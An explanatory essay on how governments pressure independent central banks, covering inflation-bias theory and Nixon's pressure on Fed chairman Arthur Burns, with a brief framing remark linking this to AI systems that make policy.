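# How governments have bent independent central banks, from Nixon and Burns to Erdoğan's Turkey, and what this predicts for AI systems that make policy

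## What does central bank independence protect, and how can a government get round it?

A central bank is the public institution that issues a country's money and steers its short-term interest rates, mainly by setting one of them, the policy rate. In the United States, a group of Federal Reserve officials called the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets this rate, known as the federal funds rate. A central bank's mandate is the set of goals the law gives it, such as stable prices or high employment. The bank is independent if it can set the policy rate to meet those goals without instructions from the government.

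Most of the world adopted central bank independence quickly. Dozens of central banks already had it when Britain's new Labour government announced independence for the Bank of England in 1997 (Forder 2022, *The fallacies of central bank independence*). Romelli (2024), in *Trends in central bank independence*, scored the central bank laws of 155 countries from 1923 to 2023 and found legal independence still rising in rich and poor countries alike. Yet governments in the United States (under Richard Nixon and again under Donald Trump), Argentina, Hungary and Turkey all pressured banks that had a legal right to refuse them. Governments that let AI systems decide rates, benefits or contracts will face a similar problem, since whoever can retrain or replace such a system can change what it decides.

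### Jobs first, prices later

A cut in the policy rate makes loans cheaper, so households borrow to buy houses and cars, and firms borrow to expand and sometimes to hire. Prices move later, because many firms and workers have already fixed their prices and wages for the months ahead, and because people take time to revise their inflation expectations, which they use to set prices and negotiate wages. The benefits of a rate cut therefore tend to come before the inflation. A rate rise tends to reduce borrowing and hiring before it lowers inflation, which is why keeping inflation low will now and then be highly unpopular (Money and Banking, *A Primer on Central Bank Independence*, 2015).

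A government with an election coming is tempted to exploit that lag. The economist William Nordhaus developed this idea into a theory, the political business cycle, in 1975. *Alternative Approaches to the Political Business Cycle* (Nordhaus, 1989) restates the theory, which assumes that voters judge a government by the recent past and don't try to predict how it will perform, while the government cares only about winning. Such a government will fight inflation early in its term, when voters have time to forget the pain, and stimulate the economy as the vote approaches, so that the resulting inflation arrives after the election. Because every government does this in turn, average inflation is also higher.

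One objection is that voters who know what the government knows and look ahead will not be fooled by a boom just before an election, so a government that understands this will not bother to create one. Nordhaus reviewed this objection and himself doubted that a clear pattern would show up across countries with such different institutions. *Political Cycles in OECD Economies* tested the 1975 theory on three decades of data from 18 rich countries and generally rejected its predictions for output and unemployment. This is evidence against a regular cycle, but weaker evidence against the temptation to create a boom before an election, since an average over 18 countries can hide a few governments that gave in to it.

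The lag has better support, at least for prices. The economist Drechsel used the daily schedules of American presidents to trace the effects of presidential pressure on the Federal Reserve. He found that interest rates fell within a few quarters and prices were still rising four years later. The effect on output was not distinguishable from zero, so a president who presses for a boom may only raise prices.

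### The inflation bias

The second argument for independence does not assume cynical politicians or forgetful voters. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained it with houses on a flood plain. Suppose a society would rather have no houses there, but would build dams to protect any that existed. If the government announces that it will never build the dams, nobody believes it, because everyone can see that building them will be sensible once the houses stand. So people build the houses, and the government builds the dams. The government does what is best at each step, but the result is worse than if it had been able to commit itself in advance. Economists call this the time-consistency problem, and the committee for the economics Nobel Prize (2004) described it as the paper's key insight.

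Inflation works the same way. Surprise inflation gets people working and producing more than they otherwise would, and a government may want this for decent reasons: taxes and other distortions can hold output below the level that people themselves would prefer. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, wrote the policymaker's problem as one line, a cost $z$ to keep as low as possible:

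$$z = \frac{a}{2}\pi^2 - b(\pi - \pi^e)$$

Here $\pi$ is actual inflation and $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expected when they signed their contracts. $a$ measures how much inflation hurts, and $b$ measures how much the policymaker gains from each point of surprise inflation.

Let $a = 1$ and $b = 4$, with inflation in per cent. Once people have formed their expectations, each extra point of inflation brings a gain of 4 and does harm about equal to the inflation rate already reached. The policymaker therefore raises inflation until the gain and harm are equal, at 4 per cent (in general, $b/a$). To see the effect on jobs, suppose also that normal unemployment is 5 per cent and that each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by half a point.

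| People expect | They get | Unemployment | Cost $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 0 |
| 0% | 4% | 3% | −8 |
| 4% | 4% | 5% | 8 |
| 4% | 0% | 7% | 16 |

The policymaker wants the outcome in the second row, where people expect low inflation, inflation turns out higher, and unemployment is 3 per cent. But people know that a policymaker who is free to choose will choose 4 per cent inflation, so they expect it. The economy ends up in the third row, with the same unemployment as in the first and inflation four points higher. Leaving the third row is hard because, as the fourth shows, delivering stable prices when people expect 4 per cent inflation causes a recession.

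Reputation can help, because cheating is less appealing if it means that nobody trusts the policymaker next year. How much it helps depends on how much weight the policymaker gives next year. In Barro and Gordon's version the loss of trust lasts one period. With the numbers above, a policymaker who gives next year 90 per cent of the weight of this year can credibly promise inflation as low as about 0.2 per cent, while one who gives it half the weight can't credibly promise less than about 1.3 per cent. A government facing an election looks a lot like the second policymaker, so this account, like Nordhaus's, links inflation to elections.

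None of this directly calls for an independent central bank. Debelle and Fischer pointed out in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* (1994) that Barro and Gordon were arguing for a fixed rule, which a technical office could apply. Independence alone doesn't change the result, because an independent banker with the same $a$ and $b$ as the government will also pick 4 per cent. The usual answer, from the economist Kenneth Rogoff, is to appoint someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does. A banker with $a = 4$ would choose 1 per cent. But such a banker also does too little when a shock hits output, so even in Rogoff's model the ideal banker cares about something besides inflation. Another answer is to fine the banker for inflation. In the example, a penalty of 4 per point cancels the temptation to inflate, and the banker chooses zero.

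*Central Bank Independence* (2020), a paper from the London School of Economics, accepts that governments can't permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, but argues that this is not in itself a reason to take control of interest rates away from ministers. It also raises a historical objection, that those who brought inflation down in the 1980s included Geoffrey Howe and Nigel Lawson, elected politicians who ran the British Treasury.

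### Goals, instruments and the government's need for money

Debelle and Fischer distinguished two kinds of central bank independence. A bank with goal independence chooses what to aim for, and could decide, for example, that steady output matters more than steady prices. A bank with instrument independence chooses how to reach its goals, mainly by setting the policy rate. When they wrote, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand had instrument independence but not goal independence, because a contract with the government specified its inflation goal. The Federal Reserve had a good deal of both, because its mandate was vague. A bank under orders to make the money supply grow at a given rate would have neither.

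The distinction matters for judging governments. A government that openly sets a bank's goal takes away no instrument independence at all. Debelle and Fischer thought this the better arrangement, and in their data for 17 industrial countries, lower inflation went with a legal goal of stable money and with the bank's freedom to set rates and to refuse to finance the government. (These were small samples with wide margins of error, so the finding is suggestive at best.)

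A central bank's freedom to refuse to finance the government guards against fiscal dominance, in which the government's need for money decides monetary policy. In Debelle and Fischer's simplest model, the government does not borrow. If it fixes spending at 25 per cent of national income and taxes at 22 per cent, the bank must print enough money to cover the remaining 3 per cent, and inflation is whatever rate raises that sum. The bank's governor and board then have no control over monetary policy.

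Public debt gives a government another reason to want surprise inflation, which shrinks the real value of what it owes. Barro and Gordon put American public debt in 1981 at about $1 trillion, so one percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government, more than the $8 billion the Federal Reserve raised by creating money that year. The larger the debt, the larger $b$ becomes. *Central bank independence under political pressure* (Lehmus and Pitkäranta, 2026) counts growing fiscal dominance among the main risks to Western central banks today, along with the spread of secondary goals beyond price stability.

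### Independence in law and in practice

Economists usually measure independence by reading the law on how long a governor serves, who appoints the board and whether the bank may lend to the government. Debelle and Fischer warned that legal provisions may not be followed in practice. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026) update their work of thirty years ago in a survey, *Central bank independence*. They report that from 2016 on, reforms raised legal independence in 35 cases and lowered it in 7, but they also cite Ana Garriga, who finds many reforms that lowered it over the past two decades.

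In a second version of the survey, *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, Eijffinger and de Haan (2026) find substantial evidence that legal independence does not shield central banks from political pressure, that the pressure often changes policy, and that populists are not the only ones who apply it. A passage in Unassuming Economist's *Central bank independence* gives their conclusion that legal independence is necessary but not sufficient. They quote Rogoff's view that the letter of the law means little once political support has gone. They also reject the idea that a bank under attack should quietly give the government what it wants in order to keep its legal status. Otmar Issing, a former chief economist of the European Central Bank, thought this would destroy the independence the bank was trying to save.

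Most of the evidence supports the prediction that independence delivers low inflation, according to *Central bank independence* (de Haan, 2025). Debelle and Fischer raised two weaknesses in the older evidence. The link between legal independence and low inflation held among rich countries but disappeared when poorer ones were added to the sample. Countries whose people hate inflation may also choose both low inflation and an independent bank, in which case independence may not be the cause. Even with an independent bank, bringing inflation down could mean a large loss of output. In the early 1980s West Germany, with its independent Bundesbank, lost output worth about 3.6 per cent of GDP for each point of inflation it removed, against 1.8 per cent in the United States.

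### Five levers

A government that wants lower rates than its central bank will give it has five main ways to get them.

1. Private pressure: a president, a minister or a go-between asks for easier money in meetings and calls that the public doesn't see.
2. Public attack: leaders blame the bank or its governor in speeches and posts, so that saying no becomes costly.
3. Replacing people: the government dismisses a governor early, pushes one to resign, or fills vacancies with loyal candidates.
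4. Rewriting the law or the mandate: parliament changes the bank's goals, its powers or the make-up of the body that sets rates.
5. Taking the balance sheet or the statistics: the government takes the bank's reserves, makes it lend to the treasury, or distorts the price figures by which people judge it.

The legal scores measure only some of this. Garriga (2016) divides independence into personnel, financial and policy independence, which cover the rules on appointments, lending and who sets interest rates. A phone call changes none of these rules, so the scores miss personal contacts between politicians and central bankers. Drechsel counted over 800 such contacts between American presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016, more than a third of them one-on-one.

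A government that has given its central bank more independence in law can also win back control by choosing the governor, which SUERF's *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline* calls a "seesaw effect". Public attacks can help too, because a bank that has lost public sympathy is presumably easier to purge or reform. *Populism and central bank independence*, by Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan, argues that independence becomes fragile when politicians portray independent institutions as obstacles to the will of the people.

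### Capture or democratic direction?

A formally independent body is captured when, in practice, it makes its decisions to suit those in power. But elected governments are supposed to have some say over monetary policy, so not every change they bring about counts as capture. A rough test is how the change came about. An open, lawful and general change looks like democratic direction, as when a parliament debates and votes for a new inflation target that also binds later governments. It looks more like capture when a leader privately presses one governor for a rate cut before an election, because the influence is hidden, personal and timed for political advantage.

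Debelle and Fischer discuss a model by the economist Susanne Lohmann in which the government can overrule the central bank but faces a penalty for doing so. In equilibrium the government never uses this power, but the threat makes a cautious banker respond more strongly to large shocks. The public ends up better off than if the government had no such power.

Some cases are harder to judge. Private contact need not be pressure, since, as Drechsel notes, a president in a recession may just want to know what the Fed chair thinks of the economy. Timing can also mislead. Nordhaus reviews another theory, by the political scientist Douglas Hibbs, in which left-wing parties accept more inflation for the sake of jobs and right-wing parties accept fewer jobs to keep inflation low. A newly elected government that wants easier money may therefore be doing what its voters asked for. A majority can also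 pass a law that is open, lawful and general on paper but in practice puts its own people in charge.

The deepest disagreement is over how much independence a democracy should want. Debelle and Fischer feared that bankers who answer to no elected body would grow too conservative and neglect short-run job losses. Cochrane (2025), in *Central Bank Independence*, argues that independence is not an absolute virtue and must come with accountability, a limited mandate and limited tools. Eijffinger and de Haan, who defend independence, also want more accountability than most banks now face. They say people often equate accountability with transparency, and they want it to include the ability to sanction a central bank that misses the goals in its mandate. If sanctions include dismissal, firing a governor after years of high inflation counts as accountability, but a government could give the same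 official reason when it fires a governor for refusing to cut rates.

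## What did Nixon do to get easier money from Arthur Burns?

Richard Nixon, the Republican US president from 1969 to 1974, wanted the Federal Reserve (the Fed) to lower interest rates and let the money supply grow faster in time for the November 1972 election. Arthur Burns, the Fed's chairman from February 1970, was an economist and an old friend from the Eisenhower administration of the 1950s. Nixon pressed him in private and refused to let him choose new members of the Fed's board, while White House staff attacked him through the press.

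The record is unusually good because Nixon taped White House conversations and Burns kept a journal. Abrams (2006), in *How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns*, transcribed the taped conversations about monetary policy. There are no official transcripts and the sound is often poor, so some of the wording is Abrams's best guess.

### The lesson of 1960

In March 1960, when Nixon was vice-president and preparing to run for president, Burns warned him that the economy would probably dip before the November election. Burns urged easier credit and, where justifiable, more military spending. Nixon took the advice to Eisenhower's cabinet, where most thought the government should not use these powers unless a major recession was clearly on the way. Unemployment rose, and Nixon lost to John F. Kennedy. In his 1962 book *Six Crises*, Nixon told this story and credited Burns with being right. Herbert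 Stein, who later chaired Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers, confirmed that Nixon blamed the defeat partly on unemployment. Abrams doesn't test whether Nixon was right, but the belief helps explain why a president would follow the money supply month by month.

In October 1969 Nixon announced that Burns would replace William McChesney Martin at the Fed. John Ehrlichman, Nixon's domestic policy adviser, described Nixon's 23 October meeting with Burns in a memoir that Abrams quotes. Nixon complained that Martin had always acted six months too late, told Burns to keep the country out of a recession and invited him to visit privately at any time. He then referred to "the myth of the autonomous Fed". He said appearances would matter because senators might ask about their friendship, and that Burns should pass messages through Ehrlichman.

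Ehrlichman published this thirteen years later, so the words may not be exact. But Nixon said something similar in public, as a joke. According to Time magazine, Nixon called Burns one of the most independent men he knew, and the next day, at Burns's swearing-in, hoped that "independently he will conclude that my views are the ones that should be followed".

### Burns holds out

Interest rates fell a long way during the recession of 1970, and by early 1971 Burns thought the Fed had done enough. The Econlib essay *Nixonflation* quotes Nixon's White House tapes from those months. In February Burns told Nixon that the economy lacked confidence, not money, and that flooding the banks with more money could cause awful problems in 1972 and beyond. In March Nixon wanted to think about "goosing" the economy from late summer, because easier money takes time to have an effect. Burns answered that lower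 rates might speed up an international monetary crisis.

Nixon also used go-betweens. In an interview quoted in Econlib (2007), the economist Milton Friedman recalled that Nixon asked him in 1970 or 1971 to urge Burns to increase the money supply faster. George Shultz, the White House budget director, carried messages to Burns for much of the period.

*Arthur F. Burns Handwritten Journals* describes a meeting of economic officials on 5 March 1971 at which Nixon "talked like a desperate man" and scolded those who would not sound cheerful about the economy. Burns concluded that Nixon would do anything to win again. Two weeks later, Burns told Nixon privately that sniping in the press had no influence on Fed policy. Yet he also said that what was right for the economy had never conflicted with Nixon's political interests, and that if it ever did, he would come to Nixon at once to look for a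 solution with him.

Nixon promised to stop the sniping, and it stopped for a while. Around the end of April, Burns even told Nixon that short-term rates needed to rise promptly. On 28 June, Nixon and John Connally, the Treasury secretary, told Burns to stop arguing in public for policies that Nixon had rejected, especially a wage and price review board. Burns replied that he owed Congress his honest views.

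Burns wrote the journal partly to explain himself, so it is probably better evidence for what the White House did than for how firmly he resisted. The federal funds rate does fit his account, though. It was 4.82 per cent at the start of 1971, 5.07 per cent at the start of July and 5.32 per cent in October. Until the autumn, the pressure had not got Nixon lower rates.

### The leaks of July 1971

The sniping resumed in July. According to Abrams, as Econlib quotes him, Nixon told Ehrlichman and the chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, to have the aide Charles Colson leak a story about a recommendation to enlarge the Fed's Board of Governors. The FOMC consisted of the Board's seven members and five of the twelve regional Reserve Bank presidents, so seven new governors would have held half the seats on the Board and more than a third of those on the FOMC.

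The story appeared on 28 July and reported that Nixon planned to double the size of the Board to bring it "under the Executive Branch", according to Hackley (1972), *The Status of the Federal Reserve System in the Federal Government*. Hackley also records that the White House denied this almost immediately. Late that afternoon Nixon spoke to Connally for two minutes. The Miller Center, which publishes the tapes, lists proposed changes to the Board in its log of the call, but marks the entry as uncertain. *In the Beginning*, a thesis chapter on the Fed under Burns, quotes an anonymous official who called such reforms "bananas", and says most commentators thought Nixon only wanted to send Burns a message.

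In another leak, anonymous officials falsely told reporters that Burns, who was preaching wage restraint, had asked for a large pay rise. William Safire, a Nixon speechwriter, later wrote that Burns had suggested a pay cut. Burns said that he had refused an increase for himself and wanted it to start with his successor. On 4 August Nixon corrected the story at a press conference, and the next day he assured Burns by telephone that he did not intend to change the Fed's structure. Burns wondered in his journal whether Nixon had been behind the pay story. There is no evidence either way in the tapes that Abrams transcribed, but Nixon's order about the Board story makes the suspicion reasonable.

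Appointments were a more lawful way to influence the Fed, since the president nominates its governors. In July Nixon told Shultz that Connally was looking for the "easiest money man" in the country, and added, "I want a man on that board that I can control." Shultz then told Burns that Nixon had already picked a successor to William Sherrill, a departing governor.

For a few weeks in August Burns thought he had won that choice back. On 15 August Nixon announced a 90-day freeze on wages and prices, close to what Burns had been urging since May 1970, and stopped foreign governments from exchanging dollars for gold. Burns argued against the second step but promised to support the whole package. In the second notebook of his journal (*Transcript of Arthur F. Burns' Handwritten Journals*, 2007), Burns recorded his impression that during the weekend at Camp David when Nixon settled the plan, the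 president "was governed mainly, if not entirely, by a political motive".

### The tapes, October 1971 to February 1972

By Drechsel's count, Nixon spoke with Burns about every five days in the second half of 1971. Abrams dates the first conversation he transcribed to 10 October, but it may have taken place at the end of the month. The tape's number is close to that of a tape from early November, and the journal records a private meeting about money on 29 October.

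In that conversation Nixon warned that his would be "the last Conservative administration in Washington". He dismissed the idea that the banks had too much money to lend. Burns said they had plenty to lend, and feared that interest rates would explode and that he could lose control of his Board. Nixon asked whether this meant a recession in 1972. Burns predicted a recovery and did not offer to cut rates.

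At a larger meeting on 28 October, Connally pressed Burns over slow money growth. Burns reminded him that two months earlier the Treasury had complained that money was growing too fast. In the first days of November Nixon sent Burns a stern letter predicting disaster unless the money supply grew. The Miller Center log of a conversation from that week has entries for this letter, Wall Street and a comparison with 1959 and 1960. On 6 November a friend told Burns that Nixon was getting financial backers to write to the Fed and demand easier money. Burns had no proof at first, but by late November he had heard by telephone from two of the men approached by Peter Flanigan, a Nixon aide. Burns told Nixon that the campaign would only harm the administration.

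On 10 November Burns told Nixon by telephone that the Fed was cutting its discount rate, the rate at which the Reserve Banks lend to commercial banks, by 25 basis points to 4.75 per cent. In Abrams's account of the call, Nixon made no new demand. Burns said the cut would help Nixon argue against a congressman who wanted more government spending. The rate had also been 4.75 per cent in July, so the Fed must have raised it in between, and this cut only reversed that increase.

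In their next call, on 10 December, Burns reported another cut, to 4.5 per cent, and said he meant it to put the FOMC "on notice" that he wanted more aggressive steps at its meeting the following Tuesday. Nixon was delighted and told him to "kick 'em in the rump a little". "Time is getting short," Burns said. "We want to get this economy going." Unemployment had just risen from 5.8 to 6 per cent.

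The FOMC met on 14 December and voted unanimously for easier policy, but several members had reservations. George Clay, of the Kansas City Reserve Bank, voted "reluctantly". J. L. Robertson, a governor, had "serious doubts". Alfred Hayes, the head of the New York bank and the committee's vice-chairman, thought great caution was needed and would have preferred to discuss the discount rate before the Board changed it. By then only four of the twelve Reserve Banks had adopted the lower rate. The Federal Reserve's press release *Board approves decrease of discount rate at the Reserve Banks* (1971) names Boston, St Louis, Kansas City and San Francisco.

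On the Christmas Eve call, which did not include Burns, Nixon asked Shultz whether they had moved Burns on the money supply "about as far as we can turn it right now". Shultz said that the Fed had voted to increase it and that Burns had committed himself, but that "we'll have to keep after him on it". Shultz thought it had been useful to show Burns that he did not fully control appointments to the Board. Nixon compared Burns with Chief Justice Warren Burger and said he wouldn't let Burns "name his people" either. A Miller Center log from the same month lists John Sheehan as an appointee, near an entry for Burns's recommendations, and the Federal Open Market Committee's *Memorandum of Discussion* (1972) shows Sheehan on the committee a year later. Nixon never nominated Frederic Malek, whom Burns apparently wanted.

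On 14 February 1972 Nixon met Shultz and Ehrlichman before seeing Burns. Shultz said the money supply was starting to grow and he wanted it to keep growing. Nixon suspected Burns was only sounding optimistic as an excuse for doing less. "War is going to be declared if he doesn't come around some," Nixon said. Minutes later he told Burns that the "dry spell" in money growth in late 1971 might already have done irreparable harm, given how long money growth takes to affect the economy. Burns denied it. "I really don't care what you do in April," Nixon said, but what happened before then could hurt them in November. Because of the lag, anything the Fed did from April on would reach voters after the election. Later Burns said the banks were loaded with money and looking for borrowers.

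The Fed had already done most of what Nixon wanted. The federal funds rate had fallen from 4.59 per cent on 10 December to 3.43 per cent. Over the previous two months M1 (cash and checking accounts) had grown at an annual rate of 10 per cent, and M2, which adds savings deposits, at 12.8 per cent. Abrams thinks Nixon and Shultz were probably watching M1, whose growth had slowed to 4.6 per cent in the second half of 1971. M2 grew by 13.4 per cent over the whole year, so they might have had less to complain about if they had watched M2 instead.

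Abrams writes that Nixon and Burns did not discuss monetary policy in their last private talk on tape before the election, on 29 September 1972. The log in the Richard Nixon Foundation's *Tape 788, Conversation 5* does list discount rates, the money supply and interest rates, but it doesn't show that Nixon asked for anything.

Another accusation about 1972 is harder to believe. In 1974 *Fortune* alleged that Burns, unable to talk the FOMC out of raising rates, had walked out and returned saying he had just spoken to the White House. Burns denied the whole story, as did Andrew Brimmer, a governor who often opposed him. *Fortune* replied only that unnamed others at the meeting remembered it differently.

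### Rates, money and prices

Abrams's figures show how the economy moved around these conversations.

| Date | Federal funds rate | Discount rate | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1970 | 8.71% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| January 1971 | 4.82% | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| July 1971 | 5.07% | 4.75% | 6.0% |
| January 1972 | 4.05% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| July 1972 | 4.49% | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| November 1972 | 5.06% | 4.5% | 5.3% |
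| November 1973 | 9.71% | 7.5% | 4.8% |

The federal funds rate fell by more than five points from January 1970 to mid-February 1972. Nearly four points of that came before 1971, mostly in a recession, when a central bank would normally cut, so not all of the fall can be credited to Nixon. The drop of almost two points between October 1971 and February 1972 is more suspicious, because the economy had been growing again for about a year. M1 grew by 4.5 per cent in 1970, by 6.8 per cent in 1971 and at an annual rate of 7.6 per cent in the first half of 1972. Rates were rising again by the summer, and the Fed tightened sharply after the election.

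Consumer prices rose by 5.3 per cent in 1970, 3.3 per cent in 1971 and 3.6 per cent in 1972, then by 9.6 per cent in 1973 and 11.8 per cent in 1974. The low figures are misleading because the government controlled wages and prices from August 1971 and lifted the controls in stages during 1973. Some of the later jump must have come from price rises that firms had been forced to postpone. So the Fed's easing was probably doing more harm in 1972 than that year's inflation figure reflected, but it can't be blamed for all of the inflation in 1973 and 1974.

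### Did Nixon know what it would cost?

Nixon had a case for easier money. Unemployment was around 6 per cent, and voters hold a president responsible for jobs. At Burns's swearing-in, he had also openly claimed the right to express strong views to the chairman in private.

But Burns had warned Nixon in February 1971 about what might follow. In September, according to Econlib, Friedman told Nixon that the controls might hold inflation down until the election, and that "a great upsurge" would come afterwards. Abrams and Butkiewicz (2012), in *The Political Business Cycle*, studied the tapes and concluded that Nixon understood the risks of the monetary policy he wanted and accepted long-term costs to the economy for short-term political benefit. They concluded the same about the wage and price controls in a paper that Econlib (2016) quotes, and Abrams told the University of Delaware that the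 controls failed just as Nixon had predicted.

The evidence seems stronger for the controls, because Nixon himself made the prediction about them. He could have heard the warnings about money and thought them too gloomy. He may also have cared less about inflation than his advisers did, since he said he had never seen anybody "beaten on inflation in the United States" but had seen many beaten on unemployment. But the remark about April is hard to defend as concern for the unemployed, who would have needed jobs as much after the election as before it.

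## Was Burns coerced, or did he believe in his own policy?

Burns chaired the Fed from February 1970 to early 1978, during the Great Inflation, the rise in American inflation that began in the late 1960s and ended in the early 1980s. The main explanations of the period agree that the Fed kept money too easy, as Nelson (2004) points out in *The Great Inflation of the Seventies*, but they disagree about why. A rule keeping presidents away from the chairman might have prevented some of the inflation if Nixon forced Burns to ease, but it would only have protected Burns's mistake if he believed that higher interest rates could do little about inflation.

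Economists have offered four explanations, and each implies something different about what Burns thought and what the evidence should look like.

| Explanation | What Burns thought | What should set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Nixon coerced him | Easier money was risky | The Fed eases when Nixon presses and tightens once he has gone |
| He believed in the policy | Higher rates would barely slow inflation | Burns says so before taking office, and argues for other remedies even when Nixon objects |
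| The Fed mismeasured the economy | There was plenty of room to grow | Inflation forecasts come out too low, and colleagues with the same figures also want to ease |
| Politics constrained any chairman | Higher rates would work, but Congress and the public wouldn't stand for them | The Fed stays loose under other presidents and tightens when the public will accept it |

### Coercion

The best evidence for coercion is how sharply Burns changed course. *Does Monetary Policy Matter?* (Romer and Romer, 2023), which draws on detailed records of FOMC meetings from 1946 to 2016, reports that in July 1971 he told the committee he would accept a somewhat higher federal funds rate to slow money growth. The leaks and Nixon's private demands followed. On 11 January 1972, Burns called a special meeting, saying that the stance of monetary policy seriously worried him.

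Little in the economic outlook explained the hurry. The Fed's staff forecast 6 per cent growth for 1972, after inflation. Robert Mayo, president of the Chicago Reserve Bank, remarked that their projections had barely changed in four weeks, though their tone had become rather pessimistic. Burns wanted the Fed to guide policy by the quantity of bank reserves but failed to win a majority in a preliminary vote. He then proposed making reserves grow at an annual rate of 20 to 25 per cent that month, even if the federal funds rate had to fall to 3 per cent. The committee agreed, with three members dissenting. Romer and Romer count this as the only time in seventy years that the Fed set out to lower a steady unemployment rate while accepting that inflation might rise.

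The evidence of motive comes from Burns's journal and Nixon's tapes, and Abrams concludes from the tapes that Nixon's pressure worked. Allan Meltzer, a historian of the Fed, argues more broadly that the Fed felt bound to support what presidents and Congress wanted, above all low unemployment. He cites Burns's later words as evidence that Burns knew the Fed could have stopped the inflation.

But Burns did have an economic reason to worry in January 1972. In December, the staff had projected that M1 would grow at an annual rate of only 0.8 per cent over the last four months of 1971. Burns was due to testify to a congressional committee on 9 February, and he told his colleagues that he would find this figure hard to justify. Both parties had backed the growth programme that Nixon announced the previous August. So Burns was answering to Congress as well as to Nixon, at least judging by what he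 told the FOMC, though he did not mention Nixon's demands there.

### Belief

The economist Robert Hetzel argued in 1998 that Burns did not see inflation as mainly a monetary problem. Nelson built on this work and calls the general idea "monetary policy neglect". On this view of inflation, unions win large wage rises and firms pass the cost on in their prices, even when many workers are unemployed. Raising interest rates then raises unemployment and does little to slow price rises, so the sensible remedy is for the government to limit wages and prices directly.

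Burns said much the same to the FOMC in June 1971. Romer (2005), in *Commentary*, quotes the minutes, in which Burns judged that monetary policy "could do very little to arrest an inflation" resting on wage costs. He had expressed the idea many times before he became chairman. He also kept calling for the remedy that goes with it, a wage and price review board, until Nixon and Connally told him to stop, which suggests he was not only following orders.

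Nelson's comparison with Britain makes it harder to blame Nixon. He studied coverage in 22 American and 12 British newspapers and found that policymakers in both countries blamed inflation on costs and neglected the role of money. British inflation reached about 25 per cent in 1975 without Nixon or Burns, although British politicians also wanted high employment. Romer similarly points out that inflation had taken hold in the other big industrial countries by 1970, but she accepts that some of them imported it from the United States through fixed exchange rates.

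J. Bradford DeLong's 1997 account of the Great Inflation is harder to classify. Romer lists him among those who stress mistaken economic ideas, while other economists cite him for the claim that the Fed lacked a political mandate to bring inflation down. He may well have held both views.

Burns seems to have held more than one view of monetary policy, which makes it harder to explain his conduct by belief. Seven weeks after saying that monetary policy could do very little, he warned the FOMC that rapid money growth was causing considerable trouble and would cause more. The two statements are compatible if he thought loose money could make inflation worse but tight money could not cure it. But on that view, he had no reason to think the surge in money growth in early 1972 was safe, unless he trusted the price controls to contain it.

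### Mismeasurement

To judge whether the economy is overheating, a central bank needs to estimate the natural rate of unemployment, the lowest rate the economy can sustain without inflation speeding up. It can't observe this rate. If it guesses 4 per cent when the truth is 6, it will mistake a shortage of labour for a surplus and, in good faith, keep interest rates too low. The economist Athanasios Orphanides argues that this happened in the 1970s.

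His main evidence concerns how strongly the Fed responded to inflation. When inflation rises by a point, a central bank has to raise its policy rate by more than a point. Otherwise the real cost of borrowing falls and the economy speeds up further. Nelson collects estimates of this response. Based on data that statisticians later revised, the Fed appears to have raised its rate by only 0.47 to 0.67 points for each point of inflation between 1966 and 1979. Orphanides used the forecasts and estimates of slack that officials had at the time and got 1.64, within the range of 1.44 to 2.13 that others estimated for the years after 1980. Burns's Fed may therefore have been fighting inflation about as hard as its successors did, but with wrong information about the economy.

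Romer's figures support the same conclusion. She used the staff's confidential forecasts to infer the natural rate of unemployment they had in mind, assuming that every forecast change in inflation came from unemployment being above or below that rate, an assumption she calls "somewhat heroic". Her estimate for February 1970 to June 1975 is 3.1 per cent. Someone who believed that would have seen a very large amount of slack in 1971, when unemployment was 6 per cent. Romer attributes the low estimates to a bad theory and Orphanides attributes them to measurement error, but the difference hardly matters for judging whether Nixon coerced Burns, because in both accounts the Fed meant well.

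### Political constraint

In 1979, after leaving the Fed, Burns gave a lecture called "The Anguish of Central Banking", which Weise (2008) quotes at length in *Political Constraints on Monetary Policy During the U.S. Great Inflation*. Burns said that the Fed could have stopped the inflation at any time in the previous fifteen years, but did not because it "was itself caught up in the philosophic and political currents" of the age. He said the public had come to expect more benefits and steady jobs, and the Fed would have frustrated the will of Congress by refusing to accommodate this. So it tightened policy from time to time, drew violent criticism and eased before inflation had ended. Burns conceded that the Fed may sometimes have overestimated the risks of tightening more.

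Romer doesn't believe Burns's claim that he was constrained. She sees "wishful revisionism" in his lecture and finds no sign in the minutes of the early 1970s that he wanted one policy and argued for another. Her suspicion is fair, since a chairman who presided over high inflation would prefer to think he had been constrained rather than mistaken.

To answer this, Weise read the chairmen's speeches and the FOMC's records from 1969 to 1981, looking for the reasons behind each turn in policy. He found Burns voicing two fears in FOMC meetings. The first was that Congress would retaliate against the Fed. In April 1970 Congress was considering a housing bill with an amendment from Senator William Proxmire that would have made the Fed lend cheaply to home buyers. Burns warned that unless Congress dropped or changed the amendment, the Fed would before long be in the position of "some Latin American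 central banks". His second fear was that causing a recession would be futile, because the government would spend so heavily to end it that inflation would return stronger than before.

These fears narrowed the choices before anyone voted. In June 1973 the staff ran simulations that kept unemployment between 4.5 and 5 per cent, because they considered anything higher unacceptable. Burns and Frank Morris, the president of the Boston Reserve Bank, approved. Morris thought the country might tolerate 5 per cent for some time, but not 6.

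Price controls, which Burns sincerely believed in, added a constraint that was partly of his own making. While wages and prices were controlled, higher interest rates looked unfair, and a government committee was already asking lenders to hold them down voluntarily. In August 1972 Burns assured the FOMC that there were no political constraints on interest rates, but then described the widespread opposition to higher rates and concluded that the Fed "should not be eager" to raise them. The next month he warned that a confrontation with the administration over interest rates would be extremely disturbing, and the committee left its target roughly unchanged until the end of the year.

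If Weise is right, it isn't obvious that anyone captured the Fed. Congress created the Fed, and deferring to a programme both parties had voted for was closer to accepting democratic direction than giving in to private telephone calls would have been. However, neither Congress nor the public voted for the inflation.

### Colleagues, forecasts and later chairmen

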